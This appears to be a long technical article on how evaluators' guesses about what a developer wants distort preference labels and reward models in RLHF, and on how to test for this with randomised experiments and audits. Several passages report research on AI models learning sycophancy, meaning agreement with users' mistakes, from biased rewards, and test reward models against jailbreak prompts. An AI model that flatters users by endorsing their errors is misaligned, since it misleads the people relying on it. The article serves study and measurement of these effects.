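At $\beta = 1$, the assistant gives each answer as often as evaluators chose it. Below 1, it exaggerates the majority. At $\beta = 0.1$, if 60 of 100 evaluators chose an answer, the assistant gives it 98 times in 100. This happens whether or not a cue produced the majority. A demand effect therefore does the most damage on pairs where it determines which answer the majority chooses.

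Real training seldom gets this far, because the exact solution would require the probability of every possible answer. Developers instead use algorithms that approximate it. They also monitor how far the model has moved because, as Lambert notes, a very large distance can be a sign of a fault.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured the shortfall in four open models. They counted how often a model assigned a higher probability to the answer people preferred than to the other answer. Perfect training would typically have achieved this for 73 to 99 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and on whether they adjusted for length, but the models did so for only 40 to 54 per cent. Preferred answers tend to be longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities, which accounts for some of the gap in the unadjusted figures.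 The models are also small by current standards, but the result is still a good reason not to read the factor of 3,000 as a forecast.

Developers trained several of these models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the assistant directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues show that perfect training leads to the same odds with either method, so a developer can't avoid the distortion by leaving out the reward model.

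Imperfect training doesn't always soften the effect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with a small $\beta$ a model tends to collapse onto a few outputs, because it can't represent the ideal mixture and concentrated outputs earn more reward. The analysis covers rewards that only distinguish valid from invalid answers. If the same collapse occurred with a reward learned from preferences, the assistant might stop giving the direct answer altogether.

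### When only some evaluators respond

The calculation so far gives every evaluator the same shift, although some people won't notice a cue and others won't care. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the arithmetic for a mixed group. They are concerned with evaluators under strain, who may come to prefer answers that validate feelings at once and delay any advice. Let $p_0$ be the normal probability of choosing an answer, $f$ the fraction of labels made under strain, and $d$ the change in probability for those labels. The overall share is

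$$(1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0 + d) = p_0 + f d.$$

If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, a 50 per cent share becomes 53 per cent. The fitted reward difference then rises by about 0.12, which multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 1.3 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by 3.3 at $\beta = 0.1$. The effect on one pair matters little, but if the shift recurs across a class of prompts, the assistant learns it as a general habit.

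The same arithmetic applies to a cue. If a quarter of the evaluators in the painkiller example respond to it, the cautious answer's share rises to 45 per cent and the direct answer keeps its majority. The cautious answer would gain a majority only if more than half of them responded.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also consider evaluators who work in groups, for instance for the same vendor. With 1,000 people in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent people. Hiring more people into the same five groups would never raise this above 50. In their model, correlation makes the average shift harder to estimate but doesn't change its size. If each vendor's managers give different hints, adding vendors helps to average out the effects, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a hint in the guideline that all vendors use.

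Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit. They collected no labels, chose their numbers for illustration, and point out that nobody has directly measured the correlation among evaluators who do this work. Most of the public evidence on strain comes from content moderation. Only the paper's arithmetic carries over to demand effects, because strain is a different cause from evaluator awareness. An exhausted person may prefer a soothing answer without any thought of the developer.

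### Which behaviour becomes more common

Answers to a prompt differ in many ways besides caution, so cautious answers can receive a bonus from the cue and still become rarer if they are worse in other ways that evaluators penalise. Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when training makes a behaviour more common, using sycophancy as their example. They average $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers the reference model would give, separately for those that agree with a user's mistake and those that correct it. Training makes agreement more common if the average for the agreeing answers is higher, and less common if it is lower.

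When training pressure is weak, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough to predict which will become more common, but under strong pressure a few exceptional answers can change the result. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95 per cent of the correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the rest a reward of 5. The agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and under weak pressure ($\beta = 5$) they become more common. Under strong pressure ($\beta = 1$), they become rarer because the few correcting answers with a reward of 5 are boosted so much. A developer who finds that the reward model gives a bonus for some feature therefore can't be certain that the assistant will show more of it.

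The effect also depends on how the reference model answers before training. Shapira and colleagues note that training has almost nothing to amplify where the reference model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes. A large enough factor can still overcome a low starting share. In this example, cautious answers differ from the others only in the bonus. If they make up half of the reference model's output, a factor of 5 raises their share to 83 per cent. If they make up 1 per cent, the same factor raises it only to about 5 per cent, but a factor of 3,000 raises it to 97 per cent.

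To find out how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models trained on human preferences. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the kept answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest.

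This is good evidence that a bias in the reward affects behaviour, but weaker evidence about why the reward is biased. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in style, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. The largest reward model had about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. The researchers suggest that evaluators may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's misconception. In either case, the preference would be sincere and would not require a belief about what the developer wants.

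### A condition that nobody recorded

An evaluator's guess about what the developer wants affects her label, but the guess is not an input to the reward model. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call any such influence hidden context. Other examples are who the evaluator is, which instruction she followed and what mood she was in. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it would win against the other possible answers, assuming that every pair is equally likely to come up.

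Under this rule, each comparison counts as one vote, however strongly the evaluator felt. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose customers mostly come from wealthy families. Most of them would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes, while the few who need the grant need it badly. The reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out. The rule also gives full weight to weak demand effects, because a vote changed out of a faint wish to please cancels a vote based on a serious objection.

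If hidden influences add independent noise of the same kind to every answer, the reward model still ranks the answers by their average value to evaluators. A cue that favours cautious answers breaks this condition because it doesn't affect all answers equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

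Their experiment used a public Anthropic dataset in which evaluators had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, without indicating which instruction applied to each pair. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers.

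| Labels used for training | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with evaluators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both, instruction not recorded | 25% | 68% |

These are real preference labels, and the combined model learned a compromise that neither group of evaluators had been asked for. But the instructions were official and openly conflicted, and the two halves also covered different kinds of request. A cue that evaluators have to guess at would probably have a smaller effect.

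### When the distortion matters little

A reward model can learn a shift in evaluators' preferences only if the shift correlates with some feature of the answers. Evaluators who think the client values speed may decide hastily, but haste doesn't favour either cautious or direct answers, so it mostly adds noise. A cue that favours whichever answer is on the left also mostly adds noise, provided the software shuffles the positions.

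In clear-cut pairs, most evaluators still prefer the better answer. If 95 per cent would otherwise choose it, a shift of 0.8 in log-odds against it leaves it with about 89 per cent. However, a reward model applies what it learns from some pairs to others, so if it learns from close pairs to add a bonus for caution, it may add that bonus everywhere. If the shift is equally strong on clear-cut pairs, the model learns the same bonus from them, even though the majority still prefers the same answer.

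Other training signals can also outweigh the preference labels. If the reward from preferences makes up a tenth of the total reward, the factor becomes $e^{0.1\,\delta/\beta}$, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the shift of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 5. The other signals reduce the effect only where they score the answers differently. No automatic check exists for the tone of advice about a cover letter. Solutions to an equation can be checked automatically, but two right solutions get the same score, so the choice between a warm explanation and a curt one still depends on the preference reward.

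### How much assistants still depend on human labels

Outsiders can't measure how much human labels influence the assistants of 2025 and 2026. According to Lambert, professional workforces still produce datasets for the most popular models, but the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. A small contract for human labels costs about $500,000, and many teams new to the method instead have an AI model judge the answers or use a reward model someone else trained. Lambert expects AI feedback to take over more of the work.

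In some fields, developers don't need a judge, because software can construct a preference pair from a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematical problem, or from a poem that obeys a rule about its first letters and one that doesn't. Developers also train models directly on rewards from automatic checks. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, notes that this kind of training has its own practices for limiting drift, so values of $\beta$ from preference training don't carry over to it. Human preferences probably matter most for what software can't check, such as tone, tact and how much caution is enough. Evaluators are also most likely to wonder what the developer wants when they judge these qualities. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update confirms that the company still used ratings from ordinary users to train a leading assistant in 2025.

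An AI judge that replaces human evaluators may still carry what people taught it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for newly generated pairs of responses during the training of Tulu 3, an open family of models. A later stage used automatic checks and no new preference labels, but one of its components started from a reward model trained on preference data. They suggest that a judge that learned a bias from its own evaluators could pass it on to models whose outputs no evaluator has labelled. Nobody has shown that this happens with demand effects. Developers who use another company's model as a judge would find it hard to rule out, because they usually can't learn what that company told its evaluators.

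## Testing for demand effects with a randomised experiment

A developer can estimate the shift δ in the reward model formulas by running an experiment. The developer randomly assigns evaluators to two groups, which label the same answer pairs under instructions that differ in one cue. If the groups' choices differ by more than chance would explain, the cue caused the difference. Nobody seems to have published such a test on an assistant's answers, so the methods and effect sizes below come from economic games, survey experiments and psychology studies, nearly all of them conducted online.

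### One cue, two versions

Suppose a project is meant to collect evaluators' own views on medical answers, and its instructions include the sentence "The client is particularly worried about unsafe advice." A manager suspects that this sentence makes evaluators choose cautious answers.

She should test the sentence rather than the whole guideline, because two guidelines differ in dozens of ways and she wouldn't know which difference mattered. One version keeps the sentence. The other replaces it with an irrelevant one, such as "The client expects the project to run until the spring", so that both versions are the same length.

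The software then randomly assigns each evaluator to one version and keeps them on it. If it randomised by pairs of responses instead, every evaluator would see both versions, and anyone who noticed that the sentence appeared only some of the time could guess what the experiment was about. Sorting evaluators by start date or vendor is not an adequate substitute for randomisation, since those who sign up first may be keener than the rest. Where evaluators sit together and talk, the software has to assign whole teams, and the experiment then needs many teams.

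Both groups judge the same pairs, so that neither group receives more pairs in which the cautious answer is better. The pairs appear in random order, with the answers randomly placed on the left or right. Most pairs should be close calls, because a hint can hardly change a choice on which 95 per cent of people agree. Several hundred different pairs are better than twenty, because an effect measured on only twenty may not hold for others.

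Before collecting any labels, the manager writes down the outcome to measure, in this case the share of labels that favour the cautious answer. Someone who hasn't seen any choices marks which answer in each pair counts as cautious. Without this plan, the manager might be tempted to check caution, length, politeness and confidence and report whichever one changed. With four independent outcomes and no real effect, there is about a 19 per cent chance that at least one passes the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

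The plan should also specify which participants to exclude, based only on information from before they read their instructions. The driving-game experiments show the risk of excluding people on later grounds, because their exclusion rules removed a much larger share of some groups than of others.

### Separating being watched, training an AI and being scored

Evaluator awareness has three parts, which projects usually introduce together. The ultimatum-game experiments had this problem because the same people were told about the AI training and shown a webcam. An experiment can vary each part separately by giving every evaluator one randomly chosen statement from each row of this table.

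| What varies | Half the evaluators read | The other half read |
|---|---|---|
| Being watched | "A member of our team will read your choices together with your name." | "Nobody will see your name next to your choices." |
| Training an AI | "Your choices will train an AI assistant." | "We're studying what people like. We won't train an AI on your choices." |
| Being scored | "We'll compare some of your choices with reference answers. Your bonus depends on the result." | "Everyone receives the same payment, whatever they choose." |

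The three statements give eight combinations, with 27 of the 216 evaluators in each. Every comparison still uses all 216, because 108 people are scored and 108 aren't, and the other two statements are spread evenly over both halves. Testing whether the statements reinforce each other takes more evaluators. To detect that scoring matters 5 points more among people who are training an AI than among the rest, the developer needs four times as many evaluators as to detect a 5-point effect of scoring overall.

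The developer has to make each statement true. Software can score a person from her worker number, for example, without anybody reading her choices. The statement about training is harder, because professional evaluators know what their work is for and won't believe that this batch has a different purpose. The experiment therefore needs new people who could plausibly be doing either job, but they will be less like the workforce the developer wants to know about.

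Scoring also makes people read more carefully, and careful readers may choose cautious answers for good reasons. Including some pairs where one answer contains a plain factual error helps test for this. If scored evaluators catch more of these errors than unscored evaluators do, at least part of their shift toward cautious answers may come from careful reading. If they catch no more errors but still choose more cautious answers, it is more likely that they are guessing at the reference answer.

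### Pushing evaluators in both directions

An experiment like this tests a cue that somebody has already noticed, but there may be others, such as a pattern in the worked examples or what people have read about the client in the news. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) proposed a method that doesn't require the researcher to find the cue. The researcher tells one group that they expect more of some behaviour and another group that they expect less of it. If these statements have a stronger effect than any hints in the ordinary instructions, the behaviour people would show without any demand effect must lie between the behaviour of the two groups.

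Let $a$ be the share of cautious choices without any demand effect, which nobody can observe. Let $a^L$ be the share under the ordinary instructions, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ the shares under hints towards caution and away from it. The method rests on two assumptions:

$$a^- \le a^L \le a^+ \qquad \text{and} \qquad a^- \le a \le a^+.$$

Monotonicity, on the left, is the assumption that people on average follow a hint or ignore it, rather than defy it. Bounding, on the right, is the assumption that the true share lies between the results of the two hints. For comparing settings, the researchers add a third assumption, that a wider gap between the hint groups goes with a larger hidden demand effect. Without it, a wide gap shows only that a large effect is possible.

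Monotonicity is easy to check, but bounding isn't, since $a$ is unknown. The researchers derive it from a model of how a participant combines what she already suspects with the hint. Let her belief run from −1 (certain that the developer wants direct answers) to 1 (certain that it wants cautious ones). If she has picked up a belief of $p_L$ in favour of caution and then reads an opposite hint of strength $p_T$, her new belief is

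$$\frac{p_L - p_T}{1 - p_L\,p_T}.$$

With $p_L = 0.3$ and $p_T = 0.5$ this comes to −0.24, so the hint has reversed her belief and her choices give a valid lower limit. With $p_L = 0.7$ it comes to 0.31, so she still believes the developer wants caution, though less firmly, and the supposed lower limit is too high. The limit is therefore valid only if the hint is at least as informative as everything the evaluator has already picked up.

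De Quidt and colleagues tried the method on 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 online participants. In the weak hint, the researchers said what they expected, for example that people who read these instructions would give more (or less) than they normally would. Both versions were honest, because the researchers did expect each group to follow its hint. The strong hint told participants that they would "do us a favor" by giving more or less. The table shows the gap between the two hint groups for some of the tasks when participants played for real money.

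| Task | Gap with weak hints (standard deviations) | Gap with strong hints (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between money now and in a week | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Pressing two keys for ten minutes, no bonus | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| The same with a bonus per 100 points | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Investing in a risky project | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Dividing a dollar with a stranger | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Returning money to someone who trusted you with it | 0.29 | 1.06 |
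| Average of all 11 tasks | 0.13 | 0.6 |

For a choice between two answers that splits people roughly evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points. If hints affected labelling as much as they affected the average task, the share of cautious answers would differ by 6 or 7 points between the weak-hint groups and by about 30 between the strong-hint groups. The difference a developer should expect depends on how obvious its wishes are. De Quidt and colleagues think that the weak hints already reveal more about what the researchers want than a typical study does, and they take the weak-hint difference of 0.13 standard deviations as a sign that demand effects are usually modest.

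In a further experiment, the same people did a task first without a hint and then with a strong one. About 65 per cent moved in the requested direction, 30 per cent didn't change and 5 per cent moved the other way, which supports monotonicity. The hints had about the same effect as when separate groups received them. A developer could therefore let evaluators finish their ordinary work and then add a short batch with a hint, at little extra cost. The labels from that batch should stay out of the training data.

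### A labelling example

Suppose that evaluators given the ordinary instructions choose the cautious answer in 55 per cent of pairs. A second group reads "We expect that evaluators with these instructions will choose the cautious answer more often than usual", and chooses the cautious answer in 61 per cent of pairs. A third group reads the same sentence with "less often" in place of "more often", and chooses the cautious answer in 50 per cent.

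If the assumptions hold, the share without any demand effect lies between 50 and 61 per cent. The ordinary instructions may have raised the observed share by up to 5 points, lowered it by up to 6, or had no effect. The 11-point gap between these bounds is 0.22 standard deviations, towards the upper end of the effects that weak hints had in the games.

The reward model has learned a log-odds difference of 0.20, while the true difference is between 0 and 0.45. Assume for simplicity that all pairs are alike, that the assistant starts out giving both kinds of answer equally often, and that β is 0.5. Ideal training would then produce the cautious answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 71 per cent if the labels were undistorted. Whether this range is acceptable depends on the product, but the developer at least knows that demand effects haven't turned a clear minority into a majority.

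Sampling error widens the range. If each group provides as much information as 1,560 independent labels, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 48 to 63 per cent. The neutral share can also fall slightly outside the range between the two hint groups. With the weak hints in the investment game, people without a hint invested 54 per cent of their dollar, compared with 52 and 47 per cent in the hint groups. The difference between 54 and 52 could easily have arisen by chance, but a large gap of this kind would mean that many people were defying the hint.

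Developers often care less about a share than about a difference, for instance whether a new assistant's answers beat the old one's by more under one guideline than under another. The lower limit on that difference comes from comparing the better condition under a hint against it with the worse condition under a hint in its favour. De Quidt and colleagues did this for the key-pressing task, where a bonus raised output by 0.69 standard deviations. The limits were 0.67 and 0.75 with weak hints, and 0.23 and 1.21 with strong ones. People offered a bonus but told that working less would be a favour still worked harder than people offered no bonus and told that working more would be a favour, so a wish to please can't account for the whole effect of the bonus.

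Bounding is the assumption most likely to fail in a labelling project. To see whether their hints were strong enough, the researchers looked at five earlier studies of giving that had varied participants' anonymity or the presence of a foreigner. Giving fell by about 21 per cent on average in those studies, while the weak hints changed it by 17 per cent and the strong hints by 42 per cent. A weak hint of a single sentence thus had roughly as much effect as those laboratory conditions. But an evaluator who has received an agreement score every week for three months may know the developer's taste far better than she could learn it from a sentence. With experienced evaluators, it would be wise to use the strong hints as well as the weak ones and accept the wider limits.

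### Experiments in which the hint did nothing

Other researchers have told participants a study's purpose outright and seen almost no change in their responses. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science designs with more than 12,000 people and randomly varied what they told participants about the hypothesis.

One of the five designs resembles preference labelling. Participants saw two news items side by side, each with a random headline and a random source, and picked the one they would rather read. Some learned that the researchers expected people to choose sources friendly to their own party. In a later round, others learned that the researchers expected the reverse, because people like to keep an open mind. Neither statement moved choices in the stated direction. Participants who knew the hypothesis were if anything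 slightly less likely to confirm it in the first round, but not in the second. The other designs also showed no effect of revealing the purpose.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, this worked in one study and perhaps in another. People are less willing to attack a country when they read that it is a democracy, and the bonus increased this difference by 14 percentage points. In a study on welfare, the bonus increased the difference by 5 points, which was of borderline significance. Participants from Qualtrics, a survey company, didn't respond even to the money.

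*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) also reports null results. The 2,254 participants played a dictator game, judged a moral dilemma or took part in a study of attitudes to groups. Those who learned the hypothesis believed it was what the study was testing, but they behaved like the other participants. De Quidt and colleagues had found that their weak hint affected behaviour in the dictator game, so the choice of task alone doesn't explain why the results differ.

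*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, by Coles and colleagues, combines 252 effects from 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), or about 10 percentage points on an evenly split choice. But the effects varied so much that the effect in a new study could be anywhere from 0.46 standard deviations in the opposite direction to 0.89 in the expected one. The average is therefore nearly useless as a correction for a particular project, and subtracting 10 points from every share of cautious answers would often make the data less accurate.

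### Which of these situations is paid labelling?

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. De Quidt and colleagues measured the level of a behaviour, such as how much people gave, while Mummolo and Peterson measured whether the hint changed the difference between two experimental conditions. If a hint makes everyone 5 points more favourable in both conditions, the difference stays the same and their method can't detect the shift. This could have hidden a shift in four of their designs, but not in the news experiment, where the outcome was how much the source affected people's choices. A preference label resembles the news experiment in this respect, so that null result is the hardest to reconcile with large demand effects in labelling.

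Attention also matters. Without any hint, a third of Mummolo and Peterson's participants picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Stating the hypothesis explicitly raised this by 14 to 19 percentage points in their first survey, so about half of the people who read it still couldn't identify it minutes later. The Qualtrics participants, who ignored the bonus, were also harder to inform. A blog post on this research, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), concludes that demand effects may be absent only because people weren't paying attention. De Quidt and colleagues found somewhat larger responses among people who passed an attention check, but on Mechanical Turk the difference was not significant, and only about 10 per cent had failed.

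People may also be easier to push when they have no settled opinion. Most people have no firm view on how many cents of a dollar to send a stranger, but they know which news channels they dislike. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*. They tested whether a dishonest researcher could use strong hints to fake a result, first with 236 students and then with two online groups. The hints didn't erase any of the well-established differences they tested. For instance, people overvalue a 1-in-10 chance of winning $10 and undervalue a 9-in-10 chance, and they still did so when the researchers asked for the opposite. But in the one comparison where there should have been no difference, opposite hints created one in the larger online samples. The equivalent in labelling is a pair of answers that evaluators find about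 equally good.

Evaluators on a paid project read their instructions more closely than survey participants do, because they have to pass a test on them. They may work under the same instructions for weeks, and they can see from their score whether they have guessed what the project wants. A scored project is therefore closer to Mummolo and Peterson's bonus condition on Mechanical Turk than to their surveys without a bonus. In the bonus condition, the effect grew by 14 points in one study and by a less certain 5 in the other. An unscored project with a dull, neutral guideline probably resembles the surveys without a bonus, and a developer may well find no effect. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review the evidence in economics in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026) and conclude that good design is normally enough and the likely impact is limited. But good design in their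 field includes paying people for their decisions and keeping the hypothesis from participants, and a project that pays for agreement does nearly the opposite.

### How many labels and how many evaluators

Suppose the manager wants to be able to detect a rise from 50 to 55 per cent. She accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding the effect if it exists. The standard formula for the number of independent labels in each group is

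$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}560.$$

The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number needed in each group. Detecting a jump from 40 to 60 per cent, as in the painkiller example, would take fewer than 100 per group.

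But labels from one person aren't independent. Someone who likes cautious answers will choose them again and again, so her fiftieth label adds much less than the first label from somebody new. If each evaluator gives $m$ labels, and any two labels from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by the factor

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

If each evaluator gives 50 labels and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The manager then needs about 5,400 labels per group, or 108 evaluators in each. The table shows the effect of having each evaluator give more or fewer labels.

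| Labels per evaluator | Labels needed per group | Evaluators needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 10 | 2,260 | 227 |
| 50 | 5,400 | 108 |
| 200 | 17,100 | 86 |

Going from 50 to 200 labels each triples the cost and saves only 22 people. The manager needs at least about 78 evaluators per group, however many labels she buys from each person, so a project with a workforce of 40 can't run this version of the experiment. It would do better to have everyone work under both sets of instructions, in random order, so that each person's own taste cancels out. However, people may notice the change, or the first hint may still influence their labels in the second half.

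The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, so the manager should estimate the real value from labels she already has. If it is 0.2, she would need 337 evaluators per group. The analysis must also account for the correlation. If she treats the 5,400 labels as independent, her margin of error will be about half as wide as it should be, and a few evaluators with strong tastes can create a difference that looks like an effect. The smaller driving-game experiments are open to this objection.

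### Asking people what they suspected

An experiment can also ask evaluators what they thought the developer wanted. This should come after the last label, because asking earlier would suggest to evaluators that the developer wanted something in particular. The first question should be open, such as "What do you think this project was trying to find out?", followed by "Did you have the impression that the client preferred one kind of answer?" Answers chosen from a list of possible purposes are easier to count, but some evaluators will pick the right one by chance.

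Participants' answers about a study's purpose can show whether they noticed the cue, but don't reliably show how much it changed their choices. De Quidt and colleagues asked participants whether the researchers wanted a high or a low result. Weak and strong hints shifted these answers by about the same amount, even though the strong hints changed behaviour more than four times as much. Some people also think of a purpose only when asked, and others don't report their suspicions, as Nichols and Maner found with participants who knew the hypothesis from the start.

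Removing everyone who guessed correctly and analysing the rest undoes the random assignment. The group with the hint contains more correct guessers, so it loses more people, probably the most attentive ones, and the remaining groups are no longer alike. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this by running two experiments in a row. They asked people to guess the hypothesis of the first experiment, then checked whether good guessers confirmed the hypothesis more often in the second. The effect was 6 percentage points larger among good guessers, with a standard error of 4, so the difference may be due to chance. If it were real and due entirely to demand, it would have inflated the average effect by 2 or 3 points.

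Orne also proposed what he called quasi-controls. In one design, people who weren't hypnotised pretended to be. According to Simply Psychology's *Demand Characteristics In Psychology*, they fooled even well-trained hypnotists. The pretenders had only the cues to go by, so the cues alone could explain any behaviour of the hypnotised people that the pretenders matched.

In a labelling project, some people would read the instructions and the pairs and, without labelling anything, predict which answer the developer hopes labellers will choose. Suppose that 80 per cent of their predictions favour the cautious answer when the instructions contain the sentence about unsafe advice, and 52 per cent when they don't. Readers are evidently inferring the developer's preference from that sentence. A few dozen readers are enough to discover this, so the manager can test six drafts of the instructions before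 she pays for a full experiment.

But people who have to guess will look harder for clues than people who are busy comparing medical answers, so the 80 per cent is closer to what a suspicious evaluator could work out than to what an ordinary one does. The predictions also don't show whether anybody would act on the guess. And if readers predict the cautious answer for a pair in which it is simply better, evaluators will choose it with or without a hint. The most useful pairs are therefore those where the predicted answer differs from the one people prefer under neutral instructions. If labels in the real project lean towards the prediction on those pairs, the manager has good reason to run the randomised test.

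### When the groups don't differ

Suppose the experiment ends with 108 evaluators in each group, and the shares are 51 per cent with the sentence about unsafe advice and 50 per cent without it. The difference isn't significant, but that alone doesn't show that the sentence is harmless. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to 4.5 points, so the manager can rule out a shift of 5 points or more, which she designed the experiment to find, but not a shift of 3 points.

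The result is reassuring if the smallest shift she had decided in advance to worry about was 5 points. If it was 2, she has learned little, and a reliable test would take roughly 680 evaluators per group. Few projects can afford this, so many will be unable to rule out small effects.

She should then check whether people noticed the sentence. If both groups gave the same answers about what the client wanted, the experiment never created the difference it was meant to test. The group shown the sentence may have skipped it, as many survey participants did. Or both groups may already have known what the client wanted, because the recruitment notice mentioned safety and the worked examples all rewarded caution. In that case, removing the sentence changes nothing, although the labels in both groups may be heavily distorted. Explicit hints for and against caution are a better test here, since a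 hint against caution can still influence people who already think the client wants it.

An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If a hint moves a fifth of the evaluators 20 points towards caution and annoys another fifth into moving 20 points away, the overall share does not change. Such a hint does less harm to the reward model than one that moves everyone in the same direction, as long as both groups label the same sorts of pairs. But if the medical specialists follow the hint and the general workforce resists it, the model will learn too much caution about medicine and too little about everything else. The manager can check for this by comparing the effect across types of evaluator and prompt, provided that she named the types in her plan. The result for each subgroup will be less precise than the overall result because it comes from fewer people.

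## Checking labels that have already been collected

Developers can't randomise the instructions for labels they have already collected. The stored data can still show when evaluators' choices changed, whether evaluators agree with their own earlier judgements, and which explanations for a change are unlikely. The data can seldom prove a demand effect, because nobody collected the same labels without the cue. Two studies from 2026 examine real judgements of AI text, so they are closer to labelling than the economic games are, but neither measured a demand effect directly.

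### Why agreement is a poor alarm

Projects often judge their labels by agreement, the share of cases in which two evaluators make the same choice on the same pair. If a share $p$ of evaluators choose answer A, two of them picked at random agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

In the painkiller example, a hint raised the share of evaluators choosing the cautious answer from 40 to 60 per cent. This reversed the majority but left the probability that two evaluators agree at 52 per cent (0.4² + 0.6²). A stronger hint that raised the share to 80 per cent would have increased agreement to 68 per cent, and the manager would probably have seen that as an improvement.

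Agreement between raters falls sharply only when a cue turns some of them against a response that a clear majority would otherwise prefer. If a hint lowers the share who prefer that response from 90 to 70 per cent, the chance that two raters agree drops from 82 to 58 per cent. But cues have the most influence when the two responses are close in quality, and a batch of harder prompts would also lower agreement.

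Measuring how often evaluators who saw the hint agree with evaluators who didn't is a weak test of the hint's effect. Two evaluators from different groups would agree 48 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for two from the same group, even though the hint shifted the share choosing a given response by 20 percentage points. The gap in agreement is always the square of the shift (0.2² = 0.04), so a shift of 5 points produces a gap of a quarter of a point. It is far better to compare the two groups' shares directly, which requires knowing who labelled what, when and under which instructions.

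### The records a check needs

Most preference datasets don't include this information. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, an analyst typically sees the prompts, the answers and the label. Timestamps are often available, but evaluator ID numbers may not be, and workload, breaks and earlier assignments are usually missing. A developer who wants these records has to decide to keep them before labeling starts.

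| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A stable number for each evaluator | Telling a change of mind from a change of staff |
| The time of each label | Comparing labels before and after an event, and finding sessions and breaks |
| The full instructions in force, including examples and question wording | Linking a shift to a particular cue |
| Scores and comments each evaluator received | Checking whether choices moved after feedback |
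| Which pairs were reference questions | Comparing scored work with ordinary work |
| Which pairs the same person judged twice | Measuring how stable her judgement is |
| Which model wrote each answer | Ruling out that the answers changed rather than the evaluators |

Recording the guideline's version number isn't enough if team leaders also send messages, because evaluators can learn more about what the client wants from a remark such as "the client liked last week's batch" than from ten pages of rules. A random code is enough to identify each evaluator.

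Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest substitutes for missing records. Gaps between timestamps show roughly when a session began and ended, and the text of the prompts shows how much distressing material an evaluator has recently seen. An analyst can also look for dates when evaluators' choices suddenly shifted and check whether they coincide with a new guideline, a new model version or a change of vendor policy, although a match doesn't identify the cause. They proposed these methods for studying strain among evaluators, but the methods work equally well for studying cues.

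### Ratings that change between similar items

If an evaluator gives very different scores to nearly the same thing, at least one of the scores is a poor measure of her settled view. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored the answers chatbots gave them in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Both scales run up to 100 points.

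The researchers used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored. They called the two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. The scores were inconsistent for 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent). The median evaluator was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their similar pairs in PRISM and 37 per cent in PluriHarms, so the problem wasn't confined to a few careless people.

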